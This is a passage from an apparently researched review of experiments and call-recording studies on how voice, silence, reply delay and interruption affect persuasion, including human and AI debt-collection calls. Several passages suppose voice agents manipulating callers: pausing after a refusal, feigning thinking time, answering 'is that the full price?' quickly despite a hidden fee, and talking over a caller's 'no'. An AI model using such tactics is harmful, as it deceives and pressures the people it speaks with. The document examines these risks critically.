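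Effects this small are easy to miss. Van Zant and Berger calculated that they would need about a thousand listeners to detect a d of 0.2 reliably. In 1980, Judith Hall found no effect of speakers' motivation to persuade, but her sample of only 43 makes this weak evidence that no effect exists.

The evidence from the first experiment was also weak (p = 0.049), and the second wasn't fully independent of it, since about half of the speakers were the same. In the second experiment, the effect on the single question about wanting to buy the television was smaller (d = 0.11) and not statistically significant. The third experiment, with new speakers and a different topic, gave much stronger evidence.

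### Did listeners notice?

People often resist when they realise that someone is trying to persuade them. Van Zant and Berger tested whether vocal persuasion works only because listeners don't notice it.

In the first experiment, half of the listeners read that the manufacturer had paid for the review. This disclosure lowered attitudes to the television by 0.18 points, while persuasive delivery raised them by 0.16, nearly offsetting the disclosure. In the second, some speakers said, as scripted, that they wanted to convince the listener to buy the television. This lowered attitudes by 0.38 points, about twice as much as persuasive delivery raised them.

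The warning did not reliably weaken the effect of the voice in either experiment. But the experiments were better at detecting an average effect than at detecting a difference between warned and unwarned listeners. For example, the first experiment could easily have failed to detect a warning that halved the effect.

In the third experiment, speakers tried a task that involved guessing emotions from photographs of faces, and each wrote a few sentences about its good points. Van Zant and Berger asked some of them to make the text persuasive. All of the speakers then read their own text in both a normal and a persuasive voice. Listeners rated, from 1 to 7, how obvious it was that the speaker was trying to persuade them. The average was 4.56 for the persuasive voice and 4.18 for the normal one.

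Van Zant and Berger conclude that listeners detected the attempt to persuade them and were persuaded anyway. This is true on average, but the difference was small, and both figures were close to the middle of the scale. Many listeners may have noticed nothing, and they could be the ones the voice persuaded. That possibility matters because the hidden-influence account of manipulation depends on what each listener understood.

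Trying to write persuasively had no reliable effect, although listeners noticed it about as much as the persuasive voice. This does not show that delivery generally matters more than wording. The speakers were amateurs writing three to six sentences, and even the comparison group had to describe the task's good points. The test of wording was also less sensitive, because it compared different speakers, whereas the test of delivery compared two readings by the same person.

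### What the speakers did with their voices

Van Zant and Berger used a speech-analysis program to measure 188 recordings from the first three experiments. When people tried to persuade, they spoke more loudly, at a higher pitch and slightly faster, and varied their loudness more. They didn't reliably change how often they paused or whether their pitch fell at the end.

Only loudness and its variation predicted listeners' attitudes. The higher pitch is surprising, because a lower voice usually sounds more confident, but neither pitch nor speed predicted attitudes. The result for speed doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier experiments, since the speakers changed their pace much less than an experimenter with editing software would.

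A follow-up with 44 new speakers dealt with two possible flaws. In the earlier recordings, speakers could have sounded louder by leaning towards the computer, so the new speakers wore clip-on microphones. They could win a gift card for the normal reading as well, so that money alone couldn't explain the difference. Loudness and its variation increased again, as did pitch. The faster pace didn't replicate, and if anything people spoke slightly more slowly when they tried to persuade.

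Loudness increased by 1 decibel on average, from 70.9 to 71.9, which is close to the smallest difference people can hear. It also explained little of the persuasion. In the analysis of the first three experiments, a persuasive reading had a standardised effect on attitudes of 0.10, which fell only to 0.09 after Van Zant and Berger accounted for loudness and its variation. Most of the effect must have come from something else in the voice, perhaps the stress on particular words, which an average over a whole recording can't capture.

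Scientific American's *How “Paralinguistic Cues” Can Help You to Persuade* advises readers to "raise your voice a bit", which goes further than the evidence because none of these experiments changed loudness alone. On a telephone, the listener also controls the volume, and one press of the button typically changes it by more than a decibel. That adjustment would affect the voice's average loudness more than its variation in loudness.

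### From a confident voice to a choice

In the last experiment, 1,313 listeners heard a review of the faces task and then decided whether to spend the rest of the study on that task or on a similar one with photographs of body posture. Van Zant and Berger had preregistered their analysis. After a normal reading, 76 per cent chose the recommended task, compared with 81 per cent after a persuasive reading. That is about five extra people in 100, though the data are compatible with anything from about one to nine.

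Van Zant and Berger used only two of the 44 speakers, a man and a woman, to make a small effect easier to detect. They picked speakers whose loudness changed by a typical amount between readings while their other vocal features changed little. This makes loudness a more plausible cause than it was in the earlier experiments. But two speakers are a poor sample of human voices, and Van Zant and Berger acknowledge that these two may have been unusually persuasive.

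Listeners also rated the speakers on four qualities that might explain why confidence persuades: how much they seemed to like the task, and how likeable, knowledgeable and forceful they seemed. The persuasive readings raised all four ratings. Likeability rose a good deal, from 4.57 to 5.28, but neither the likeability nor the knowledge ratings predicted which task people chose once the analysis took confidence and the other ratings into account.

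Listeners were more likely to choose the task the more the speaker seemed to have enjoyed it, which they apparently inferred from how sure the speaker sounded. They also rated the persuasive readings as more sincere, which may be why noticing the attempt to persuade them didn't put them off. Listeners who found the speaker pushy were less likely to choose the task.

It is less certain that the voice affected choices by making the speaker seem confident than that it affected choices at all. Van Zant and Berger randomly assigned which reading listeners heard, but they only measured listeners' impressions of the speaker. Someone who already found the task appealing might have rated the speaker as more confident for that reason. The speakers did at least report trying to sound more confident when they wanted to persuade.

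If the explanation is right, a voice agent's enthusiasm could mislead callers just as its confidence could. The human speakers had tried the task, so their enthusiasm could give listeners information about it, but a voice agent that sounds delighted with a television has no experience of watching it.

### From a recording to a conversation

The choice experiment is the best evidence here that delivery can change what people do when the words stay the same. But its listeners had little at stake, since both choices led to similar short tasks. Most listeners in the other experiments gave opinions about a television they weren't going to buy or a policy that might never affect them. People may rely less on a speaker's tone when they are about to spend their own money. The experiments on careful thinking suggest that tone would still have some effect, but they also measured attitudes rather than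 behavior.

The participants were also a narrow group. The Canadian students came from a population with an average age of 18, and Van Zant and Berger's online listeners were in their mid-thirties on average. We can't infer much from either group about how tone and pace would affect an 80-year-old who is alone at home and finds fast speech hard to follow.

These experiments also measured reactions soon after a single short recording, so they can't show whether the effect would last until a customer could cancel an order, or whether people get used to a voice that sounds certain about everything.

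A live conversation could strengthen or weaken the effect of a speaker's delivery. Callers have to prepare their replies while the speaker is still talking, which leaves less attention for judging an argument and might make them rely more on how confident the speaker sounds. The speaker can also slow down or change tone when a caller hesitates. But a caller who misses a fee that was mentioned quickly can ask to hear it again, and can object before the pitch is over.

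Recordings also leave out the social pressure of a conversation. A listener who dislikes a recommendation can click on a different answer without having to refuse anyone. A recording doesn't wait for a reply or interrupt one, so experiments that use recordings can't measure how a three-second silence affects someone who has just said no.

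## Experiments on silence, reply delay and interruption between people

Negotiation is a good setting for studying silence because each person has to answer the other and both have something to gain. *Silence is golden* (Curhan, Overbeck and colleagues, 2022) reports four studies of what happens when a negotiator stays silent for at least three seconds, about fifteen times the usual gap between turns.

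They compared two explanations of how such a silence might work. It could intimidate the other person into conceding, which would get the silent negotiator a larger share. Or it could give people time to think and notice a deal that is better for both.

### Three seconds in a job negotiation

Suppose a candidate and a recruiter are negotiating salary and office location. Getting their way on salary is worth 40 points to the candidate and 60 to the recruiter, and these values are reversed for location. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 50 points. If the recruiter wins on salary and the candidate on location, each gets 60. The total rises from 100 to 120, though each still has half. Negotiation researchers call this increase value creation, and they call taking a larger share value claiming. People often miss such trades because they assume that one side's gain must be the other's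 loss, which researchers call fixed-pie thinking.

Curhan and colleagues studied silence in a simulated negotiation over a job offer with several issues. Walsh's *In negotiation, use silence to improve outcomes for all* describes how, in the first study, a computer program found every silence of three seconds or more. Breakthroughs were more likely after these silences than at any other point, and silence was associated with more value creation. But nobody had told the negotiators to pause, so some may have gone quiet because they had already spotted a promising trade and were working it out.

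The second study dealt with this problem by privately telling one or both negotiators to use long silences. This instruction increased the total value of the deals. The silence itself probably explains the increase, although people who are trying to pause may also talk less or listen more.

The other two studies looked for the reason. In the third, negotiators who used silence showed more signs of a deliberative mindset, or thinking the problem through. This evidence is fairly weak because participants reported their own mindset after the negotiation, according to MIT Sloan's press release *Silence is golden* (2021). Someone told to pause may well assume afterwards that they were thinking. In the fourth, silence reduced fixed-pie thinking, and telling people to pause created more value than telling them to solve the problem together.

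Curhan and colleagues found little support for the idea that silence works by intimidating the other negotiator. They found no link between long silences and the share of the value that a negotiator claimed, or between long silences and how the other person felt about the deal, the process or the relationship. Curhan had expected the other person to find the silences unpleasant. These studies could have missed a small effect on either outcome, but if silence were a powerful way to extract concessions, they should have found some link with the share claimed.

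When the researchers drew attention to the recruiter's higher status, silence still created value if the recruiter paused, but not if the candidate did. Candidates who had to pause also felt worse about the process. Curhan suggests that they spent the silence worrying about the tension instead of thinking.

### The silent seller

Sales advice often recommends silence for the opposite reason. In Kenneth Smit's *Why silence is the most underestimated move in a negotiation*, a sales trainer recalls hearing a price of €1,200, answering with a drawn-out "so" and then saying nothing. A few seconds later, the seller offered to do something about the price. In Quartz's *Is silence a good negotiation tactic*, Curhan said he was surprised to find people using silence to think and prepare, not necessarily to intimidate.

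The anecdote is weak evidence, because trainers have little reason to tell stories in which silence failed. The seller may also have planned to come down from €1,200 all along. But the four studies don't refute the advice. The trainer and the seller were haggling only over price, so any gain for one was an equal loss for the other, and thinking harder couldn't help them find a trade between issues. Silence that improves a job offer with several parts could still work as pressure in a simple sale.

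The negotiators in these studies benefit from silence because they use the time to think, but a voice model may have nothing left to work out. People also usually find their own long silences uncomfortable, which limits how often a salesperson will use the tactic. UKrant's *Awkward silences* reports that when the psychologist Namkje Koudenburg asked two actors to stay silent for more than four seconds during a conversation, they had to count the seconds to stop themselves from talking. A voice agent has no such discomfort and can wait exactly as long as its instructions allow, on every call.

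The silence might instead help the customer, since three quiet seconds after a refusal could give them time to remember why the offer was a bad idea. Curhan and colleagues mainly studied the thinking of the person who chose to be silent, so their results don't show how often this happens.

They also didn't study what people said just before they went quiet. Curhan speculates that asking for a moment to think and then pausing for 15 seconds would bother people less than an unexplained silence after a question. If that is right, a voice agent could make a long wait more comfortable by saying "let me think about that", which would be hidden influence if the agent didn't need the time.

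Status affects how people use silence. *Characteristics of silence among Chinese people in intercultural communication*, an observational study, describes leaders who paused for five to seven seconds to assert authority. It isn't obvious whether callers would treat a company's voice agent as having higher or lower status than themselves. The speaker's sex may matter as well. In a research proposal titled *Silence Helps Men but Hurts Women*, Ren and Schweitzer predict that men who answer an offer with silence will seem more powerful and get a better outcome, and that women will get a worse one. They report no results. If they are right, a company could change the effect of a silence by switching its agent between a male and a female voice.

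Shorter pauses appear to work differently. *Zooming Out on Bargaining Tables* (Di Stasi, Templeton and Quoidbach, 2023) analysed 239 recordings of simulated negotiations by video call, with 380 participants. People who spoke more, faster and with fewer pauses tended to get better deals. The researchers counted any silence of 180 milliseconds or more inside a speaker's own turn as a pause. Many of these would be ordinary hesitations, so the finding doesn't contradict the benefits of long silences.

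The associations were also small. Negotiators who paused one standard deviation more than average did about 0.15 standard deviations worse, and all sixteen measures of timing and talk together explained roughly a tenth or less of the variation in deals. Esade's *The conversation dynamics that can make or break a deal* points out that talkative negotiators may have prepared better. Someone who knows their figures will hesitate less and bargain better, even if hesitation has no effect on the other side.

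### A slow "yes"

A silence before an answer is more informative than a silence in the middle of a turn, because the listener is waiting for something specific. *The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) found that in recordings of real conversation, people were less likely to accept without qualification once the gap exceeded 300 milliseconds. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more are associated with unwelcome answers such as refusals. Listeners therefore have good reason to take a delay as a sign that an unwelcome answer is coming.

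In *The interaction of inter-turn silence with prosodic cues in listener perceptions*, Roberts, Francis and Morgan (2006) played listeners recordings made to sound like telephone calls between friends. One person asked for something or gave an opinion, and the other answered "yeah" or "sure" after 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds. With each increase in the gap, listeners thought the person answering was less willing to help, or agreed less strongly, even though the answer was still yes.

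Roberts and colleagues also varied the pitch of the answer and the length of the word, and found that pitch affected listeners less than the gap or the word's length did. When the gap was under a second, and so hard to interpret, listeners tended to take a drawn-out "yeah" as a sign of trouble. A developer who changed only the pitch of a voice agent's "sure" would therefore be using the weakest of the three cues for this judgement.

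*Judgments Concerning the Valence of Inter-Turn Silence (2011)* describes the same test with native speakers of American English, Italian and Japanese in their home countries. Longer gaps lowered the ratings in all three groups, but average ratings differed between languages, so the same delay can leave a better impression in one country than in another.

*How Long is Too Long* (Kohtz and Niebuhr, 2017) repeated the finding with 28 German listeners. Perceived willingness dropped mainly once the gap passed 600 milliseconds. It also depended on the speed of the surrounding speech and on whether the gap contained silence, breathing or café noise. With so few listeners, 600 milliseconds is a rough guide at best, but the result suggests that listeners judge what fills a gap as well as its length.

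A delay seems to weaken the expectation of a "yes" without creating an expectation of a "no". *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* reports an experiment that measured the N400, an electrical response in the brain that is larger when a word is unexpected. "No" produced a larger N400 than "yes" after a normal gap of 300 milliseconds, but the two were about the same size after a gap of one second. The researchers had thought "yes" might become the more surprising answer after the longer gap, but it didn't.

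### What people do when nobody answers

In these experiments, listeners judged other people's conversations. How someone reacts to silence after their own question or proposal matters more for a sales call.

Hao, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Subsequent Actions Engendered by the Absence of an Immediate Response*, studied what people do in everyday Mandarin conversation when their proposal gets no immediate reply. Some repeated or clarified the proposal. Others softened it, for example by revising the plan or explaining their reasons. Some made further arrangements as if the matter were settled, and others withdrew the proposal.

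The sales trainer's story is an example of softening, which clearly happens. But a seller who relies on silence is counting on the buyer to soften rather than press ahead or withdraw. Hao and colleagues observed these reactions in conversations that were already happening, so they couldn't show how often a deliberate silence would produce each one.

Video calls provide a kind of accidental experiment, because a slow connection adds silences that neither person intended. *Whose turn is it anyway* reports that in all but three cases, the speaker gave the other person another chance to answer. Some repeated the question, while others prompted with a "yeah?" or added a tag question, as though the silence meant that the answer would be unwelcome.

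So a delay can change what people say next even when it has a technical cause. This supports the idea that callers will also react socially to a voice agent's delays, but not strongly, because these callers knew they were talking to a person and may not have realised that the connection was slow.

### Slow answers sound insincere

People also use delay to judge honesty. Ziano and Wang (2020), in *Slow Lies*, ran fourteen experiments on this with 7,565 participants in total. In one, 1,133 people listened to short recordings of someone answering either whether they had liked a friend's cake or whether they had stolen money from an employer. The researchers inserted silence before the answer, so its words, tone and volume stayed the same. Each participant heard only one length of delay.

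| Delay before the answer | Fall in sincerity rating, compared with an immediate answer (scale of 1–7) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.10 | No |
| 2 seconds | 0.41 | Yes |
| 3 seconds | 0.49 | Yes |
| 5 seconds | 0.83 | Yes |
| 10 seconds | 0.85 | Yes |

A five-second delay lowered the ratings almost as much as a ten-second delay. Delay explained about 4 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

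The effect was much larger in an experiment with videos of a police interrogation. Actors playing suspects denied stealing a few thousand dollars, either at once or after about five seconds. Participants rated the sincerity of the slow denials at 2.44 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.84 for the fast ones (d = 1.08). They judged the slow suspects guilty 73 per cent of the time and the fast suspects 40 per cent.

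That is an alarming difference for a five-second pause, but the participants had little else to judge by. They saw a question and a three-word denial, with no evidence, alibi or further questions. A juror or a customer usually knows more, so the pause should matter less to them. The verdicts also had no consequences for anyone.

Earlier studies had given mixed results. A 2011 meta-analysis by Hartwig and Bond found only a weak overall relation between delay and perceived insincerity (r = 0.18), and some of the studies in it found no relation or the reverse. Ziano and Wang attribute this to small samples and to many researchers having measured delays instead of changing them. Their own experiments used much larger samples and changed the delays.

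They argue that listeners imagine the slow speaker suppressing the truth and making something up. Consistent with this, delay mattered less when there was an innocent explanation, such as having to remember something from long ago, or when the answer made the speaker look bad, since few people would take time to invent an embarrassing lie. Ziano told Inverse, in *Time is money*, that telling participants to ignore response speed only cut the effect by about half. A warning to callers might therefore reduce the influence of a voice agent's timing without removing it.

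Research on deception suggests that people answer more slowly, on average, when they lie, because they have to hold back the truth and construct something else. This delay is an unreliable way to judge any one person, and it could be nearly useless for judging a voice agent. If a caller asks "Is that the full price?", the agent can say "Yes, it is" just as quickly when there is a hidden fee.

Slower replies can also help the speaker, though. Ziano and Wang cite studies in which people thought slower recommendations had taken more effort, and approved more of difficult decisions made slowly. A company could use both fast and slow replies to its advantage by having its agent answer questions about honesty immediately and pause before recommending a product. The caller couldn't tell from this timing whether the answer was true or how much care went into the recommendation.

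### Fast replies and feeling connected

Quick replies can also make people seem closer. In *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation*, Templeton, Chang and colleagues had pairs of friends and pairs of strangers talk, then rate how connected they felt. Both groups felt more connected when replies came faster.

This could simply mean that people who get on well find it easier to anticipate each other. The researchers therefore also played people clips of conversation that differed only in response times. According to Dartmouth's *When People ‘Click,’ They Respond Faster to Each Other* (2022), this showed that response time alone works as a signal of connection. But the listeners were judging someone else's conversation, so speeding up one person's replies might not make their partner feel closer to them.

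Templeton doubts that people could fake the signal. In PsyPost's *How fast you respond to someone during conversation is a signal of* (2022), she argues that the differences are too quick to control, and that people can reply so fast only by understanding the other person and anticipating where they are going. This argument is reasonable for people, but a full-duplex model could be trained to reply within 200 milliseconds with an "absolutely!" that required no understanding.

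Fast replies may matter less when people want different things. Di Stasi and colleagues studied video negotiations and found that typical reply time didn't reliably predict the deals or how much people liked each other. Delays on the video connection may have hidden a real effect, but negotiators may also care more about the other person's offer than about how fast they reply.

### One silence in six minutes

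A single brief silence can make a conversation feel worse. In *Disrupting the flow*, Koudenburg, Postmes and Gordijn (2011) showed students a six-minute video of three women talking about relationships and asked them to imagine being one of the women, Linda. After four minutes, Linda says that a teacher who has sex with students should be fired at once. In one version, the others move smoothly on to a different topic, while in the other they are silent for four seconds before doing so.

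| Rating (1–7) | No silence (18 students) | Four seconds of silence (19 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection | 1.90 | 2.80 |
| Negative emotions | 2.23 | 3.32 |
| Belonging | 5.66 | 4.89 |
| Self-esteem | 5.53 | 4.42 |
| Belief that the group agreed with Linda | 4.28 | 3.32 |

These differences are large, at roughly 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations, but each group had fewer than twenty students, so the true effects could easily be much smaller. The pattern matches an earlier experiment in which 102 students read a similar conversation. There too, a brief silence after a controversial remark increased feelings of rejection and reduced feelings of belonging.

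A third group of 23 students got the script and photographs of the women but no video, so they had no information about the timing. Their answers were close to those of the students who saw the smooth version. People seem to assume that conversations flow, so a silence does more harm than smoothness does good.

Koudenburg and colleagues conclude that the silence affected students without their noticing it. They chose four seconds because viewers in a pilot test didn't consciously notice a silence of that length but still found the conversation less pleasant. In the main experiment, students who saw the silence estimated that the others took 3.58 seconds to respond, and students who saw the smooth version estimated 3.28. Since the second group had seen no such silence, many were evidently guessing, so the estimates are not a very precise measure of what students noticed.

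If people really don't notice such a silence, it would fit the hidden-influence account of manipulation better than a salesperson's obvious wait for an answer. A voice agent could also produce such a silence by accident, whenever a caller says something personal and the software is slow.

Participants who watched the video only imagined being ignored as Linda. Koudenburg later ran a live version with the actors who had to count. UKrant reports that the people they were silent with felt hurt, excluded or even threatened. The live version is more realistic than the video but less well controlled, because the actors' own discomfort may have shown in ways other than silence.

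None of this shows that people who feel rejected agree to more. They might give in to restore the good mood, or they might want to end the conversation. Koudenburg and colleagues also suggest that people may listen more closely to others after a silence, which would hurt a seller with a weak argument.

### Interruption

Researchers can't simply count overlaps as interruptions, because friendly backchannels overlap too and two people sometimes start at the same moment.

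Di Stasi and colleagues dealt with this by having assistants mark where someone lost the chance to finish speaking. They then trained a statistical model to find similar moments in the other recordings. They treated sounds of up to a second as backchannels. By this measure, only about 3 per cent of turns were interruptions, and 26 per cent were backchannels.

Negotiators who interrupted more were less liked and got no better deals. Liking fell by only about a tenth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation increase in interruptions. This link weakened when the researchers accounted for the length of the negotiation. People interrupted more in long negotiations, and they disliked long negotiations for other reasons too. When one negotiator interrupted a lot, the other usually did as well, so it is hard to tell whose interruptions were worsening the other's mood.

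In *Attaining status at the expense of likeability* (2008), the psychologist Sally Farley found that people who interrupted seemed higher in status but less likeable. A company might accept that tradeoff for a debt-collection agent but probably not for a hotel receptionist.

How an interruption comes across also depends on the speaker's sex and the listener's habits. For *What does an interruption sound like?* (2018), the linguist Katherine Hilton played scripted conversations to about 5,000 speakers of American English. Some listeners heard overlapping talk as engaged, while others found it rude. Male listeners judged women who interrupted to be ruder, less friendly and less intelligent than men who followed the same script. A voice agent that breaks in at the same moment on every call could therefore seem lively to some callers and insulting to others, and callers could judge it differently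 depending on whether it sounds male or female.

A person who stops talking when interrupted may still refuse the offer. But interrupting could help a seller by stopping a customer from finishing an objection, which has little to do with status or liking. A voice agent could have the same effect by continuing to talk when a caller tries to say no. The negotiation data contain no evidence that interrupting helped the person who did it, but those negotiators were business students who had equal rights to speak and could interrupt back.

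### Which results concern decisions?

| Source | Delivery or timing | Outcome | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curhan and colleagues | Long silences on instruction | Value of a simulated deal | Experiment on decisions |
| Di Stasi and colleagues | Natural pauses and interruptions | Simulated deals and liking | Correlation with decisions and impressions |
| Hao and colleagues | Natural silence after a proposal | Changes to the proposal | Observation of behaviour |
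| Roberts and colleagues | Gap before "yes" | Perceived willingness | Experiment on impressions |
| Ziano and Wang | Delay before an answer | Perceived sincerity and guilt | Experiment on impressions |
| Templeton and colleagues | Response time | Felt or perceived connection | Correlation and experiment on impressions |
| Koudenburg and colleagues | One four-second silence | Belonging and perceived agreement | Experiment on impressions |

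In the only experiment here where silence changed people's agreements, it made the agreements better for both sides. This is evidence about decisions, but not quite about compliance, because neither negotiator simply made a request that the other could accept or refuse. The experiments on reply delay come closer to that situation, but participants judged someone else's "yes" instead of giving their own.

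The hotel agent that waits after "No, thank you" combines features that these researchers studied separately: the caller has refused, there is only one thing to decide, and the agent doesn't need the pause to prepare a reply. The strongest results on impressions suggest that the caller may feel uncomfortable, but the caller can relieve that discomfort either by booking the room or by hanging up.

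## What recordings of real sales, survey, collection and scam calls show

People on real calls can hang up if they don't like what they hear. Researchers with recordings of these calls and their outcomes can compare the caller's delivery with a decision that mattered. But they usually can't change the delivery while keeping everything else the same, so it is harder to tell what caused the decision.

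### Survey invitations

Conrad, Broome and colleagues (2013), in *Interviewer speech and the success of survey invitations*, analysed 1,380 calls that 100 professional interviewers made for five University of Michigan surveys. Each call ended in an agreement to take part, a refusal or an appointment to call back. People agreed in 263 calls (19 per cent), but the researchers chose the calls so that every interviewer had at least one success, so this isn't a normal success rate.

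Interviewers who never said "um" or "uh" during a call had the lowest agreement rate, about 3 per cent. The rate was about 36 per cent in calls with a few of these fillers (up to 1.28 per 100 words), then fell steadily to 12 per cent in calls with the most. Conrad and colleagues suggest that perfectly fluent interviewers sound scripted, while a few fillers make them seem to be speaking to this particular person. Interviewers' pitch also varied more in calls without fillers, which may have made them sound singsong.

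A more mundane explanation is call length. If someone says "not interested" after ten seconds, the interviewer has had little time to say "um", so quick refusals will be concentrated in the group with no fillers. A call with one filler can stay below 1.28 per 100 words only if it runs to about 78 words, which rules out the quickest refusals. By contrast, a single "um" in a 25-word call gives a rate of four per 100. The models that Conrad and colleagues report don't adjust for call length, so it could account for a good part of the curve.

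Benkí, Broome and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of speech rate, pitch, and pausing on survey participation decisions*, studied the same number of calls and also found that moderate speaking rates and pausing were associated with success. People agreed most often when interviewers spoke at about 3.5 words a second. Agreement was also highest when interviewers paused at least once during the invitation, but no more than about once every two turns.

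That pace is 210 words a minute, faster than the speed at which strong arguments lost some of their advantage in Guyer and colleagues' experiments. But a survey invitation contains little argument, and the two teams may have treated pauses differently when calculating speed.

The evidence on pitch is too inconsistent for a company to use it to choose a pitch for its voice agent. Benkí and colleagues found that interviewers of both sexes had a lower median pitch in successful calls than in refusals, although slides by one of the researchers, Kreuter, list this result only for men. More variation in pitch seemed to help female interviewers and hurt male ones. Several earlier studies had found that interviewers with higher voices did better, but two of those studies had only six interviewers each.

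### Backchannels and interruptions

Conrad and colleagues also compared how the two people took turns. They divided each turn into "moves", the smallest parts with their own purpose, such as a greeting or a question.

| Measure | Agreement | Call-back | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Householder's moves that were backchannels | 14% | 9% | 4% |
| Moves with both people talking (not counting backchannels) | 12% | 17% | 24% |
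| Householder's turns that the interviewer interrupted | 10.4% | 14.2% | 12.6% |

At least some of the householders' backchannels were a result of their decision, so the link between backchannels and agreement doesn't show that getting people to say "uh-huh" makes them agree. Backchannels rose from 18 to 29 per cent of moves after householders said something like "All right, let's do it", and fell from about 10 to 5 per cent after they said something like "I'm not interested".

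Conrad and colleagues wonder whether interviewers could reverse this by pausing longer, so that people fill the silence with an "uh-huh" and become more engaged, but they didn't test the idea. A voice agent might also be able to count backchannels to guess how a call was going and adjust its sales pitch to the customer, since people who later said they were willing were already producing almost twice as many as people who later said they weren't interested.

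Interviewers interrupted most often in calls that ended with an appointment. In one example, a woman asks the interviewer to take her off the list. The interviewer starts talking before she has finished and says that a scientific study can't drop a number. When the interviewer then asks for a better time, the woman suggests Monday.

This is some evidence that a caller can benefit by talking over a refusal, which the negotiation studies didn't show. But an appointment doesn't guarantee an interview, and the interviewer's words may have mattered more than the interruption. Interviewers most often cut in when people were saying they had no time, and usually tried to find a better time.

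Based on their results, Conrad and colleagues suggested in 2013 that an automated interviewing system could include a moderate number of fillers, or adjust its fillers, speed, pitch variation and loudness during the call according to how the person spoke. Current voice models can do much of this, but the evidence that it would work is still correlational.

### The other person's "hello"

The outcome may be partly predictable before the interviewer speaks. In *Greeting and Response*, Schaeffer, Min and colleagues (2017) used calls from a long-running study of people who left high school in Wisconsin in 1957. They formed 257 pairs in which one person agreed to an interview and the other declined. The two people in each pair were the same sex, had the same record of taking part in earlier rounds and were estimated to be about equally likely to take part again.

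In the 187 pairs with usable recordings, the 30 per cent of people whose "hello" covered the widest range of pitch had 1.74 times the odds of agreeing that everyone else had. The researchers also measured the pitch and length of the interviewer's greeting, the delay before it, and whether it matched the other person's. None of these predicted agreement at the 5 per cent significance level, though a sample this size could miss a modest effect.

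The interviewer's opening words did predict agreement. The odds of agreement were about a third lower when interviewers asked for the person by name before saying who was calling than when they used another opening, usually introducing themselves first. In a survey where half the people take part, that would be a difference of 10 or 11 percentage points. The people called were about 65 years old and already knew the survey, so younger people receiving a cold call may react differently.

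A caller who hears a cheerful "hello" may also change their delivery in response, which makes any correlation between delivery and success hard to interpret. Suppose a salesperson rings 100 people, of whom 20 are interested and will buy whatever happens, and 80 aren't interested and won't buy. The salesperson relaxes and speaks slowly to 16 of the 20 interested people, but to only 8 of the other 80. Of the 24 slow calls, 16 end in a sale (67 per cent), compared with 4 of the 76 fast ones (5 per cent). An analyst might tell the whole sales team to slow down, even though pace had no effect on whether anyone bought.

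### Likeable voices at a German bank

Randomly assigning callers solves part of this problem. *Personal Communication in an Automated World* (Laudenbach, Pirschel and Siegel, 2018) studies a large German bank that phones borrowers who have missed a loan payment. An automatic dialler assigns borrowers to agents at random. The agents follow the same script and can't change the terms of the loan or take a payment over the phone.

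Eight agents supplied recordings of their standard opening, and six or seven students rated how likeable each voice was. Four agents had voices that more than half of the raters found likeable. Of the borrowers who spoke to those four, 84.5 per cent paid within 45 days, compared with 71.6 per cent of those who spoke to the other four. A version of the paper published in the Journal of Finance in 2025 still reports an effect of likeability.

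Borrowers were matched with agents at random, so agents with likeable voices did not systematically get easier borrowers. But agents who sound likeable may also be more patient, listen better or depart from the script more skilfully, and those traits could explain some of the difference in payment rates. The comparison covers only 135 borrowers and eight agents, so one unusually good collector could produce much of the difference. Agents who didn't supply a recording had a payment rate of 85 per cent, about the same as the likeable group, but the likeability of their voices is unknown.

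Random assignment also doesn't stop agents from adapting during the call. If an agent's slower calls ended in payment more often, the agent might have slowed down because the borrower was being cooperative. To rule that out, researchers would have to randomise the delivery itself.

Speaking to an agent seems to have mattered more than which agent it was. Every borrower also received a letter with the same information, but Laudenbach and colleagues estimate that a conversation raised the chance of payment within 45 days by 17 to 20 percentage points on average. They think people feel more obliged to keep a promise to a person than to an institution. If so, a pleasant voice may help by making the obligation feel personal rather than by making a claim sound true.

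### AI debt collectors

People may not feel the same obligation when a machine calls. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that used both human and AI callers to collect late payments. In one experiment, the company randomly assigned half of the borrowers who were late for the second time to human callers. AI called the other half from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and then humans took over.

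By the fifth day, the AI group had repaid 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the human group. Human callers then narrowed the gap to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 by day 30, but it was still 0.7 points after a year. Borrowers first called by the AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to miss each of their next twelve monthly payments.

The company left its smallest debts, those under 300 yuan (about $42), with the AI permanently. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below that limit with debts just above it, which humans took over by day six at the latest. A year later, the company had still collected about 5 percentage points less on the debts left with the AI.

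This is strong evidence that the company's AI was a worse debt collector than its human staff, but we can learn little about delivery from it because so much else differed. The AI had an obviously synthetic voice, followed a script, sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and called less often than the humans did. Before April 2022, human callers were also more likely to ring a borrower's relatives or colleagues.

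Choi and colleagues removed some of these differences by looking only at the first call each borrower answered on the first day of calling. Borrowers called by the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay than those called by a human, and 18 points less likely to pay the same day. Among borrowers who did promise, those who had promised the AI were 20 points less likely to have paid by the end of the day.

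Borrowers were about as likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds as on a human caller, so the synthetic voice doesn't seem to have driven many people away immediately. But the AI's conversations were 31 seconds shorter on average, and it ended 22 per cent of its calls after a long silence. Better turn-taking might have kept some of those calls going.

The company upgraded the AI several times, mainly to improve its speech recognition and understanding. The largest improvement, between August and October 2021, raised the amount collected in the first five days by 3 percentage points. That gain probably came more from understanding speech better than from improved delivery.

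The difference between human callers was much smaller than the difference between humans and AI. Borrowers whom the company first assigned to less experienced staff repaid 1.1 percentage points less on the first day of calling, and they soon caught up. The AI's shortfall that day was 8.8 points. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less bound by a promise to a machine. If so, some of the AI's shortfall would depend on whether borrowers believed they were talking to a machine, and a better voice would help mainly if it made them forget or never realise that they were.

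This is consistent with an earlier sales experiment that Choi and colleagues cite, in which Luo and colleagues (2019) found that AI callers could sell an attractive loan renewal as well as proficient human callers, but not if they first said they were AI. The product may matter too, since accepting a good offer is easier than paying an overdue bill.

The AI debt collector dates from 2021 and 2022, so its results are a poor guide to a full-duplex model that sounds human and can answer an unexpected excuse.

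### A voice that made 22 per cent more people pay?

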